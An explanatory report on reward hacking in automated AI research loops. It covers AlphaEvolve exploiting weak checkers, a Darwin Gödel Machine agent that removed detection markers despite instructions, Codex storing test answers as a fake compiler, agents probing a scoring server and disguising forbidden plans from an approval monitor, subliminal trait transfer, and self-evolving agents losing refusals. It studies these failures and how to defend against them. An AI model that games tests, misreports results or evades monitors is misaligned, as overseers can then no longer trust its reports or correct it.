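Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the setup instead of genuine solutions. One source of loopholes was a checker that tested only some points in a continuous range, although the condition had to hold at every point.

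For example, suppose a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) − 0.5 equals 0.5 at all eleven points, so it passes, but it equals −1.5 halfway between neighbouring points. Estimating its average from the same eleven points would give 0.5, when the true average is −0.5.

The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried had this kind of weakness. The goal was a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, and the evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. The overlap of such a function changes linearly between whole-step shifts, so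 a finite number of tests gives the exact minimum.

Another exploit came up in a problem about how few triangles (three points all linked to each other) a large network can have for a given share of possible links. AlphaEvolve returned 100 lists of numbers, each describing a network. The evaluator plotted each network's share of triangles against its share of links, joined the 100 results with straight lines, and measured the area underneath. AlphaEvolve had to minimize this area.

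The flaw was that the straight lines could fall below the true minimum. A network with half of all possible links can have no triangles, while one with two thirds of them must have at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. Halfway between those two link densities, the true minimum is 11.9%, but a straight line gives 11.1%. AlphaEvolve chose its networks so that the lines cut off as much of the true area as possible, which gave it a better score than any real solution could get.

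Georgiev and colleagues fixed the score by using a known limit on the curve, which is that the share of triangles can't rise more than three times as fast as the share of links. From each result they drew a flat line to the left and a line with slope 3 to the right, then measured the area below all the lines. With only the two networks above, this rule gives 22.2% at the halfway point. That is too high, but the estimate can never fall below the true value, so the score can be improved only by finding better networks. AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct curve.

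The exploit was probably an accident that selection kept, because Georgiev and colleagues hadn't told the model what problem it was solving, only that it had to produce 100 lists of numbers. This isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes guess a hidden test. In another experiment, the prompt revealed only that the score had something to do with number theory, and the model still identified the Möbius function, a standard tool for studying prime numbers, as important.

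An exploit may also come from a program the model writes rather than from the model itself. In the project's usual search mode, the model writes a program that searches for a solution, and that program may try millions of constructions in its allotted time. Ordinary numerical optimization inside the program can then find a flaw in the checker, even if the model wrote the program without reasoning about such flaws.

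Other repairs reduced rounding errors or limited where they could occur. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast checker that rounded its numbers and a slower one that used exact fractions. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, numerical errors could have let nearly parallel cylinders pass the check, so they required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of 100 units. They also re-tested some finished solutions at more points than they had used in the search.

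The system also reportedly exploited unreliable calls to cheap language models. If a model judge wrongly accepts one bad answer in 100, a search that submits 1,000 bad answers will get about ten of them accepted. Asking the judge several times helps only if it doesn't repeat the same mistake.

### The agent that removed the markers

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own code. The agent's tools, prompts and working methods change, while its language model stays the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) mainly used the system to improve scores on programming benchmarks, but in one experiment they asked it to stop the agent from making false claims about using tools.

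When its input was very long, the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and the tool's output as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any of them.

To detect false tool calls, the agent's code put markers in the log whenever a tool ran. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers into its own text, where software could find them. Each new agent attempted three programming tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding false tool calls and, if it made none, up to 1 more for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average across tasks, with a maximum of 2.

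The run lasted 150 rounds and produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors first improved how tool use was recorded, and later versions tried fixes such as deleting a claimed tool call from the text when no tool had run. This stops the false report but doesn't make the model run the tool.

Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had replaced the markers that the detector looked for with a different log format, although its instructions said not to change them. This left the detector with nothing to find, so the model could go on inventing tool calls undetected.

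Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents while the agents rewrote themselves. The researchers report that such hacks were more frequent when the code was visible, but give no rates. If so, the proposer's understanding of the test contributed to at least some of the hacks, because hiding the code shouldn't change how often they happen by accident.

Agent 114 is harder to interpret because it cheated without seeing the checking code. The instruction to leave the markers alone may have revealed that they mattered. But a comment in the new code describes it only as using a structured format "instead of text markers". The model may have reasoned that it would stop copying the markers if they were removed, which would make the change a misguided repair rather than a deliberate hack, though it ignored an instruction either way.

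Selection would have helped the hack spread, whatever the motive. The software picks agents to modify roughly in proportion to their scores, so an agent with a perfect score is more likely to be picked. To investigate the motive, researchers could repeat the experiment with and without an explanation of what the markers are for. If agents removed the markers more often when given the explanation, that would suggest the agents were trying to defeat the detector.

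### Gains that disappear outside the test

These cases show that exploits happen, but not how often. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured the frequency on two kinds of task. A coding agent either sped up kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip, or improved algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint their paper in full in *SpecBench*, a later and larger study.

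The agent saw only a public score. For the 43 kernel tasks, the public score was the kernel's speed when run alone, while a private score measured whether the kernel sped up the training of a complete model. For the ten algorithm tasks, the public score used a few test cases and the private one used all of them. Zhao and colleagues counted a result as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one.

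By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the algorithm results were hacks. In the basic version of the loop, the three proposers (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) had hack rates between 70.5% and 84.0% on kernels and between 33.3% and 55.7% on algorithms. Claude had the highest rate on kernels and the lowest on algorithms, so the results don't show that one model is generally more prone to hacking.

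The other four versions of the loop added what Zhao and colleagues call retrospection. The model reviewed the history of the search, judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark, and passed any warning on to later prompts.

| When the model reviewed the search | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
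| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped with kernels, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason for the difference, so relying on the improvement would be risky. Reviewing every new best result lowered the rate on kernels but raised it on algorithms. An algorithm that overfits a few test cases may look reasonable, which would leave the model little to detect.

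The definition also includes results that few people would call cheating. If a kernel accounts for 1% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 0.5% of the total, which measurement noise could hide. Other results were more clearly faulty, such as kernels that switched off calculations needed for training. The rates therefore show how often a public gain was misleading, but provide little evidence about whether the model knew it was.

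Longer searches made the problem worse. The gap between the share of kernel tasks with a public gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Selection alone could cause this, because every extra step is another chance to find something that raises only the public score. But the model also sees more results as the search continues, so it could be learning about the test.

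More optimization doesn't always increase hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that used grades on a set of tasks to decide which rewritten agents to keep. The grades never measured hacking, but when the researchers tested successive agents on kernels, which weren't among the graded tasks, the later agents hacked less. The researchers couldn't identify which rewrites caused the drop.

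### A compiler made of stored answers

*SpecBench* contains a much clearer case of a model that knew what the test measured. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a complete piece of software, such as a database. The visible tests check features separately, while the hidden tests check them in combination.

One task was to write a compiler. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognized each test program and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

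This can't plausibly be an accident, because the agent had to collect the right answers and write code to look them up. The search software also contributed by discarding a genuine compiler in favour of the lookup table. The agent had written this 7,900-line compiler earlier in the same search, and it passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A proposer that refused to write the table would have prevented the bad result, and so would an evaluator that tested on programs the agent hadn't seen.

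Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, models built features that worked alone but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts couldn't share information. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, which suggests that most of the failures came from a lack of skill rather than deliberate exploitation.

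Scores on visible and hidden tests can differ even when nobody has optimized against the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a different project. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice. Its developers had tested it only on valid programs.

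### Three transactions out of 300

The program that won the transaction-scheduling task while scheduling only three of 300 transactions is harder to classify. It scored 5.06 times as high as the best program from independent sampling. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02.

Selection clearly spread the exploit once it existed. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates got the same score. These are copies and variations of one discovery, so they aren't evidence that the model found the flaw repeatedly.

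The exploit won in three of the 120 runs with GPT-5 mini. The 120 runs contained 24,000 proposals in total, so it was discovered about once per 8,000 proposals. Apparently none of the 8,000 independent samples contained it, since their best score was so much lower. If each sample had a one in 8,000 chance of containing it, there would be a 37% chance of finding none. The evidence is therefore consistent with a rare accident that is equally likely with or without feedback from the evaluator, and also with a model that only occasionally notices the flaw.

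It is unclear whether changing the proposer makes the exploit less likely. Oved and colleagues checked 118 winning programs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all of them scheduled every transaction. All three cases of the exploit came from GPT-5 mini, but that would happen about 13% of the time even if the two models were equally likely to find it.

GPT-5 mini and Gemini both found a separate flaw in Cloudcast, the data-transfer task. Its evaluator took prices from the submitted plan instead of the real network, so a plan could appear cheap by listing prices that were too low. Two winners with GPT-5 mini and three with Gemini did this. When models from different companies find the same flaw, it is probably easy to find, and switching proposers is unlikely to prevent its use.

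### How to tell an accident from an intended exploit

The model's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of intent. In one AlphaEvolve experiment, Georgiev and colleagues gave the model the scoring code for a puzzle about stacking blocks over the edge of a table. In its notes, the model explained how it used the code's allowance for rounding errors to place the blocks just inside the limit. The solution was correct, not a hack, but it shows that a model can read a scorer closely and adapt its answer to small details. Notes that don't mention a flaw are weaker evidence, because a model may not write down everything that influenced it. Finished programs usually reveal even less about their strategy than optimized prompts do.

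Researchers can also change what the model can see. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses two evaluators for each task. The agent can read one and, in some versions, edit it. The other runs in an isolated environment on data the agent can't reach. If exploits become more common when the agent can read the evaluator, its understanding of the evaluator is probably part of the cause.

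Researchers have more control over the test when they plant the loopholes themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds known shortcuts to 89 programming and computer tasks, such as a hidden copy of the solution, and records whether an agent uses them. Researchers can then forbid a specific shortcut and see whether the agent stops using it. If an agent opens the solution file after an explicit ban, an unclear instruction doesn't explain it, although the agent could still have come across the file while searching for something else.

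No single test covers every case. In the triangle problem, for example, the exploit might come from a numerical search inside a program the model wrote. Researchers would have to run that program with both the flawed score and the repaired one, and check whether the model had included anything that made sense only under the flawed score.

### Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends several checks on the programs that AlphaEvolve writes. This table compares the main checks with the exploits described above.

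| Advice | What it would have stopped or exposed | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject programs that use functions for reaching files or inspecting other code | None of these exploits, though it would block a program that reads the answers from a file | The table of stored answers, which is ordinary data by the time the program runs |
| Check that code outside the editable section is unchanged | The removal of the markers, if the logging code was outside that section | The schedule with three transactions |
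| Run each program twice on the same input | None of these exploits, though it would catch scores that depend on luck | The false Cloudcast prices, which are the same every time |
| Be suspicious of programs that finish in microseconds | Possibly the table of stored answers | The irregular functions that fooled numerical integration |
| Hide the scoring code from the model | Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's hacks | Agent 114 and the triangle exploit, which both happened without access to the scoring code |
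| Test the winners on held-out data | The table of stored answers and kernels that fail in real training | The schedule with three transactions, if the same faulty scorer grades the new data |

Testing on held-out data would have exposed the most serious failures in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but only after the search had ended. By then the loop may have used its whole budget improving an exploit, and the genuine compiler may be the only useful candidate left in the archive.

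Adding harder tests to the search has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues let the agent see tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. They suggest that more tests help when the model can build what the tests cover and lacked only the feedback.

Google also warns that when a score adds up several goals, the loop may improve the easiest one and neglect the others. It recommends giving the easiest goal less weight after two or three trial runs. None of the exploits above arose this way, so changing the weights would not have stopped them.

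A related risk is that the loop selects solutions that break a rule because they score higher even after the penalty. Google suggests increasing the penalty and, if that fails, stating in the task description that such solutions are invalid. Agent 114 shows the limits of relying on instructions. A large enough penalty for missing transactions could have stopped the scheduling exploit.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests scores such as −10,000 or −100,000 for programs that fail important checks. It also recommends partial credit, even for strict requirements, so that the loop can learn from programs that almost work. Combining the two requires care because a scaled-down penalty can still let an invalid program win. The scheduling exploit scored 21,277, while the best valid program from EvoX scored 4,386. If the penalty were 10,000 points multiplied by the share of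 missing transactions, the exploit would lose 9,900 points for omitting 99% of them and still win with 11,377.

The multiplier would have to be above about 17,100 for the valid program to rank first. At 100,000, the exploit's score would fall to about −77,700, while a program that missed three transactions would lose only 1,000 points, which preserves the benefit of partial credit. Replacing the score of any incomplete schedule with −10,000 would also stop the exploit, but the loop would get no information about which programs were nearly complete.

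All of this depends on someone thinking to count the transactions. In the two geometry problems that Oved and colleagues studied, circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, the evaluators checked the complete output from the start. None of the 240 winning programs with GPT-5 mini on these problems exploited the score.

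## When the loop trains other models

A training method produces a new model, which will act in many situations that the evaluator never tested. If the proposer's habits or values shape that model, they can spread further than they could through a packing or scheduling rule, especially in the chain of successors that Bowkis and colleagues examine.

The proposer's priors and values could enter the new model by two routes. The proposer may write some of the training data, which the new model learns to imitate. It may also choose the method, including the training objective, the public datasets and the behaviour the new model practises. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 show how such a loop works when the goal is alignment.

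### Learning from a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6.

The student, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, had to learn which of two chat replies is better. Its teacher was an older Qwen model with 0.5 billion. The score was the performance gap recovered:

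PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the same student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. The PGR is 0.75 if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 75% and the ceiling is 80%.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, shared findings and code with the others, and sent its student's predictions to a server that returned the PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four published methods.

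The comparison is somewhat biased in the agents' favor. They could submit as often as they liked, so the test data also guided their search, and the winning result was partly due to luck. But luck alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Most of the methods were easy to understand. One, which scored 0.68, trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, and then on all of them at a lower learning rate. Another scored 0.75 by keeping only the examples whose labels matched how the student already grouped similar replies.

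The agents needed help to find such different ideas. In the main run, the researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that these agents still reached almost three times the human baseline but made much less progress than the agents given directions.

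The crowding seems to come partly from the model's prior, not only from agents copying each other's successes. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiment had produced a score, and those ideas also leaned heavily towards self-training.

### Shortcuts, and a method that didn't transfer

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so its student could ignore the teacher. On a coding task, the student had to judge whether programs were correct, but agents ran the programs on tests instead. Agents also worked out which language model had written each program and which models made the most mistakes.

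Some agents extracted the answers from the scoring server by changing their prediction for only one test example at a time and checking whether the PGR went up. Others trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the best result. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 100 seeds will score about 0.05 above the method's average.

Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched one, the agents found others. Testing on different questions didn't always help, because some of the patterns held there too. The researchers therefore searched only on the chat task and kept mathematics and coding to test whether the winning ideas transferred.

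One of the two transferred methods scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, well below the best. The method corrects the teacher's labels using the student's preferences, and on production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. This was a single attempt with a simple way of reading the preferences, so a better version might work.

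### Fixing ten alignment failures

In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to repair ten specific faults. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours improving a small open model. Each method they tried had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip.

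The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these results. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives a score of 40%, while an ordinary average would give 57%. A method therefore couldn't win by doing well on one benchmark and doing badly on another.

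This design mattered, because scoring on a single benchmark gave results that didn't carry over to others. Chen and colleagues scored one team only on a benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes. The winner closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it widened the gap by 12% on a third.

With several benchmarks, the improvements carried over. For each failure, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They nearly always improved behaviour in Petri, a tool in which one model invents conversations that might provoke bad behaviour and another grades the replies.

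For comparison, 28 researchers, each with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across runs, while proposals from six researchers closed 20% on average. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result and used nearly the same idea as their best method, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

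### Cheating in the alignment loop

After the runs, Claude models read all 1,601 research transcripts and flagged 39 of them, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the model that approved proposals. Some agents did more than one of these.

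Only one flagged entry reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The researchers reported none of the flagged methods as results.

The true rate could be higher, because the final reviewer was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and may share their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the review caught most cases, since Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its misbehaviour in its reasoning. The rate also doesn't show whether agents cheat less here than in the April study, because the rules and opportunities differed.

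### Equal scores, different models

Even an honest agent influences the trained model by choosing the method. Chen and colleagues show how much this can matter in a further experiment, which repeated the search for two failures but let the agents train only with methods that a judge considered surprising.

On power seeking, the surprising method matched the benchmark score of the best ordinary method, but produced a model that behaved far better under Petri. On sycophancy, the surprising method scored higher on the benchmark, but its model behaved worse under Petri than the ordinary method's and only slightly better than the untrained model. Each comparison rests on one search per condition, so the size of the differences is uncertain. But the benchmark scores did not predict either difference, and on their own the agents would have kept to the ordinary methods.

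The checks on general ability could also miss unintended changes. The evaluator rejected a method if it clearly lowered the model's score on any of three tests, which covered knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. With the sample sizes used, the instruction-following score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points for a method to be rejected. That score fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

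A stricter check can change which model the loop selects. In a week-long search on a model with 32 billion parameters, the agents worked on ten failures at once, and the evaluator also rejected models that refused harmless requests more often than before. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0 but failed this check, and the best model that passed scored 21.6. Without the check, the loop would have chosen a model that looked much safer partly because it refused more often.

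Every agent in these searches ran on Claude, so none of this is evidence of a leak in the strict sense. Claude also graded the Petri conversations, so its idea of good behaviour entered through the evaluator too, and using a different proposer would not remove that influence.

### How far the agents recombine known techniques

If agents mostly repeat the published literature, their choices should be fairly predictable. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one reply over another. But for two kinds of failure, the agents first trained the model to imitate good answers, then switched to preference optimization once it scored better.

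Human ideas widened the search only briefly. Chen and colleagues sorted methods from the jailbreak task into eight families and measured variety as 2^H, where H is the entropy of the mix in bits. This is the number of equally common families that would give the same entropy. Teams given five different human ideas began at about 3.7 families, and teams that shared one idea began at 2.8. Both groups had fallen to about 1.3 by the second half of the search, and neither did better than teams with no human idea.

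This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting directions helped a great deal. The results may differ because the August agents first surveyed the literature, which could have given every team the same good options. The tasks and models also differed.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* more directly compares ways to organize agents. One of its tasks was to train a small language model within limits on time and file size. Four versions of the loop each submitted 200 trials. The number of distinct ideas in the table comes from the same kind of entropy calculation, applied to the wording of the proposals.

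| Organization | Effective number of ideas | Improvements found | Reduction in error measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents with assigned specialities | 135 | 16 | 0.73% |
| Ten agents with identical prompts | 41 | 10 | 0.60% |
| One agent | 62 | 14 | 0.52% |
| Ten specialists without a record of earlier trials | 122 | 3 | 0.33% |

Ten agents with the same prompt produced fewer distinct ideas than one agent working alone. Assigning the agents specialities more than tripled the number. Specialists who couldn't read about earlier trials still had many ideas but made little progress. Each row is one run, so the smaller differences in the last column may be chance.

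The study's full runs contained 1,197 trials on three tasks. Agents made improvements by combining and adapting known techniques, and the researchers found nothing as new as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The largest gain, 38.7% on a benchmark of general language ability, began when an agent found that the model was using a slow version of attention, the operation that relates words to each other. Switching to a faster version left time for later agents to train the model on more text.

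*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) shows how far recombination can go. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents turned a raw model, Qwen3-4B-Base, into a general assistant. The work took 104 hours and cost about $12,000. On the six tasks the agents worked with, the model's average score rose from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. On a second set of tasks, which the agents didn't know existed, it rose from 9.2 to 48.2, compared with 47.9 for Qwen's version.

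Every stage used a known method. The agents first trained the model on worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning, averaged the weights of several agents' models, and trained the result on its own shortest correct answers. They contributed mainly by noticing and fixing problems. One agent found that its model got stuck repeating itself when it always picked the most likely next word, as it had to in most of the tests. Reinforcement learning hadn't fixed this because it used randomly sampled answers, which rarely got stuck. The agent therefore generated a quarter of the practice answers without randomness, and all four agents soon adopted the change.

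The agents chose their data much faster. Within the first hour, all four had picked the same public collection of reasoning examples, which made up between 76% and 87% of the public data in their first training mixtures. They looked at 43 of the 447 datasets in the pool, and no agent ran a controlled comparison of the chosen collection with another.

That early choice shaped the later work. On the second day, one agent started a new line of models from different data, but dropped it when it stayed near 55 points while the team's best was near 62. The new line had been refined less, so its lower score doesn't show that the data was worse. By the fourth day, all four agents were refining variants of one model.

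Zhou and colleagues attribute the early agreement to the agents' shared prior, since all four were copies of one model. Repeating the experiment with a team of different models would test this. If the new team chose different data and reached a similar score, that would suggest the first team's choice came from its prior, whose influence 104 hours of selection had failed to remove. The researchers tested the trained model on abilities such as mathematics and coding but not on honesty or safety, so the effect of the data on its values is unknown.

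### What a ban on distillation stops

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Chen and colleagues banned it so that improvements would come from the agents' methods and not from copying Claude's good behaviour. Before each run, a monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used training text from the agent or from any larger model.

This prevents most of the influence an agent could have through data. Instead, 74% of the methods used answers from the model they were training. Agents still wrote templates for questions and scenarios, but a template carries much less of its author's character than thousands of full replies. Although 94% of methods used templated or other program-generated data, the answers came from the model being trained or from a fixed rule.

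The ban still lets an agent influence the model it trains through its choice of training method, and that choice has a strong effect. In a separate test on sycophancy, agents who could build data freely but had to use plain imitation training closed at most 4.5% of the gap. Agents allowed one more kind of training objective closed up to 18.7%, and those with free choice of method closed up to 26.4%. An agent that preferred plain imitation, for whatever reason, would have produced a much more sycophantic model without breaking any rule about data.

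Banning the agent's own text also doesn't make the data neutral. The Athanor agents couldn't use an outside teacher, but the publishers of their favourite collection had distilled it from a stronger model. That model's habits could enter the new assistant even though no agent called the model. A related problem is that training a model on its own answers can reinforce its existing faults.

### Subliminal learning

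Removing objectionable content from the data an agent writes might not be an adequate substitute for a ban of this kind, as research on subliminal learning shows. Cloud and co-authors (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. A student model trained on the remaining lists then named cats as its favourite animal more often, although the lists never mentioned cats.

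Cloud and co-authors found that the effect generally requires the teacher and student to share a base model, meaning that both start from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why this should matter. Suppose a developer gives the teacher a trait by changing its weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, while the student still has the weights θ₀. For small changes, the teacher's outputs on any set of prompts differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how outputs respond to weights. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is proportional to the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

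Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

This is never negative, so the student's weights never move away from the teacher's, even when the prompts have nothing to do with the trait. If the student has a different base model, the two sets of weights have no common starting point and the argument fails. The calculation doesn't show how strong the effect will be, and it doesn't directly cover teachers that get their trait from a prompt, as in the cat experiment.

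Later experiments suggest that the effect is real but fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it with models from the Qwen and Gemma families but not with Llama 3.1. LoRA is a cheap form of training that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. When the teacher loved wolves, the share of a Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves varied greatly with the rank:

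| Training | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9% |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 1.0% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.8% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 50.4% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 37.1% |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. At rank 32, the share fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt used in the student's training. An effect this unstable would be a poor way for a model to pass on its aims deliberately.

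Developers still can't dismiss the effect. Automated researchers with short time limits have good reason to use LoRA, and the agents' winning method for deception used it at rank 8. Nief and colleagues mostly studied harmless preferences, so their results may not apply to every trait. They also couldn't see how OpenAI trains customized versions of its models, and Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in those versions.

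In the main experiments of Chen and colleagues, Claude trained models from other companies. Those models didn't share Claude's base, so subliminal transfer was unlikely even without the ban. The danger is greater when a company uses one version of a model to write training data for another version built on the same base. Other hidden effects may not need a shared base. In October 2026, Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

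### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

In another test, closer to the case that worries people, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early checkpoint, or saved version, of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic usually gives its models.

Here the agent could only create training data, while the training method stayed fixed, which reverses the emphasis of the main experiments. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

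The comparison favours Sonnet 5, because the agent optimized against the same audit that produced the final figure, and 65% was its best result. The released model also had to meet many goals outside the ten failures. Anthropic notes that the researchers didn't test whether the improvements last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The earlier questions matter in practice because a small set of examples chosen by one model noticeably changed the behaviour of a stronger one. The simple templates leave less room for hidden influence than free text would, but nobody has repeated the trial with a different proposer to see what else changes.

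### Is lost safety a leak or a side effect?

An agent can also change itself, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and become less safe without anyone intending it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution. They studied four ways in which an agent can improve itself:

| What the agent changed | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | Trained on tasks it had generated itself | Safety scores fell for every model tested |
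| Its memory | Saved strategies from earlier coding tasks | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Its tools | Wrote tools and reused them later | 65.5% of the test cases ended unsafely, averaged over eight models |
| Its workflow | Rearranged its steps to score higher on coding | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

Unlike the other rows, the row on tools has no earlier figure for comparison, so it shows that models often write insecure tools but not that they became less careful. Models were also bad at spotting malicious code in software they had downloaded. The best of six refused to use it only 7.3% of the time, though directly instructing it to check for safety raised that to 69%.

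Ordinary optimization can explain most of the change in the workflow. The improved workflow generated three answers to each request and then combined them, which tends to help with coding. On a harmful request, the combining step could pick a detailed harmful answer over a refusal. If one attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, three independent attempts all refuse only 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time. The workflow's measured refusal rate was 5.6%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the close match is partly luck, but refusals could nearly vanish this way without any change in the model's values. Another proposer would probably have added the same step, because the score rewarded it.

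The evidence on memory is more mixed, because both the feedback and the model's own dispositions affected whether agents behaved unsafely. In one simulation, a customer-service agent stayed safe for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to offer refunds too readily, and its safety collapsed by round 60. It was pursuing customer ratings, its proxy score, at the company's expense. When Shao and colleagues gave seven models the same hand-written memories, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most likely to follow a harmful pattern and GPT-5 the least. No model behaved unsafely without the memories.

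Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. The remaining drop in refusals could have a more ordinary cause, such as a long prompt full of coding advice making any request look like routine work. Shao and colleagues could test this by replacing the memories with ordinary coding advice of the same length.

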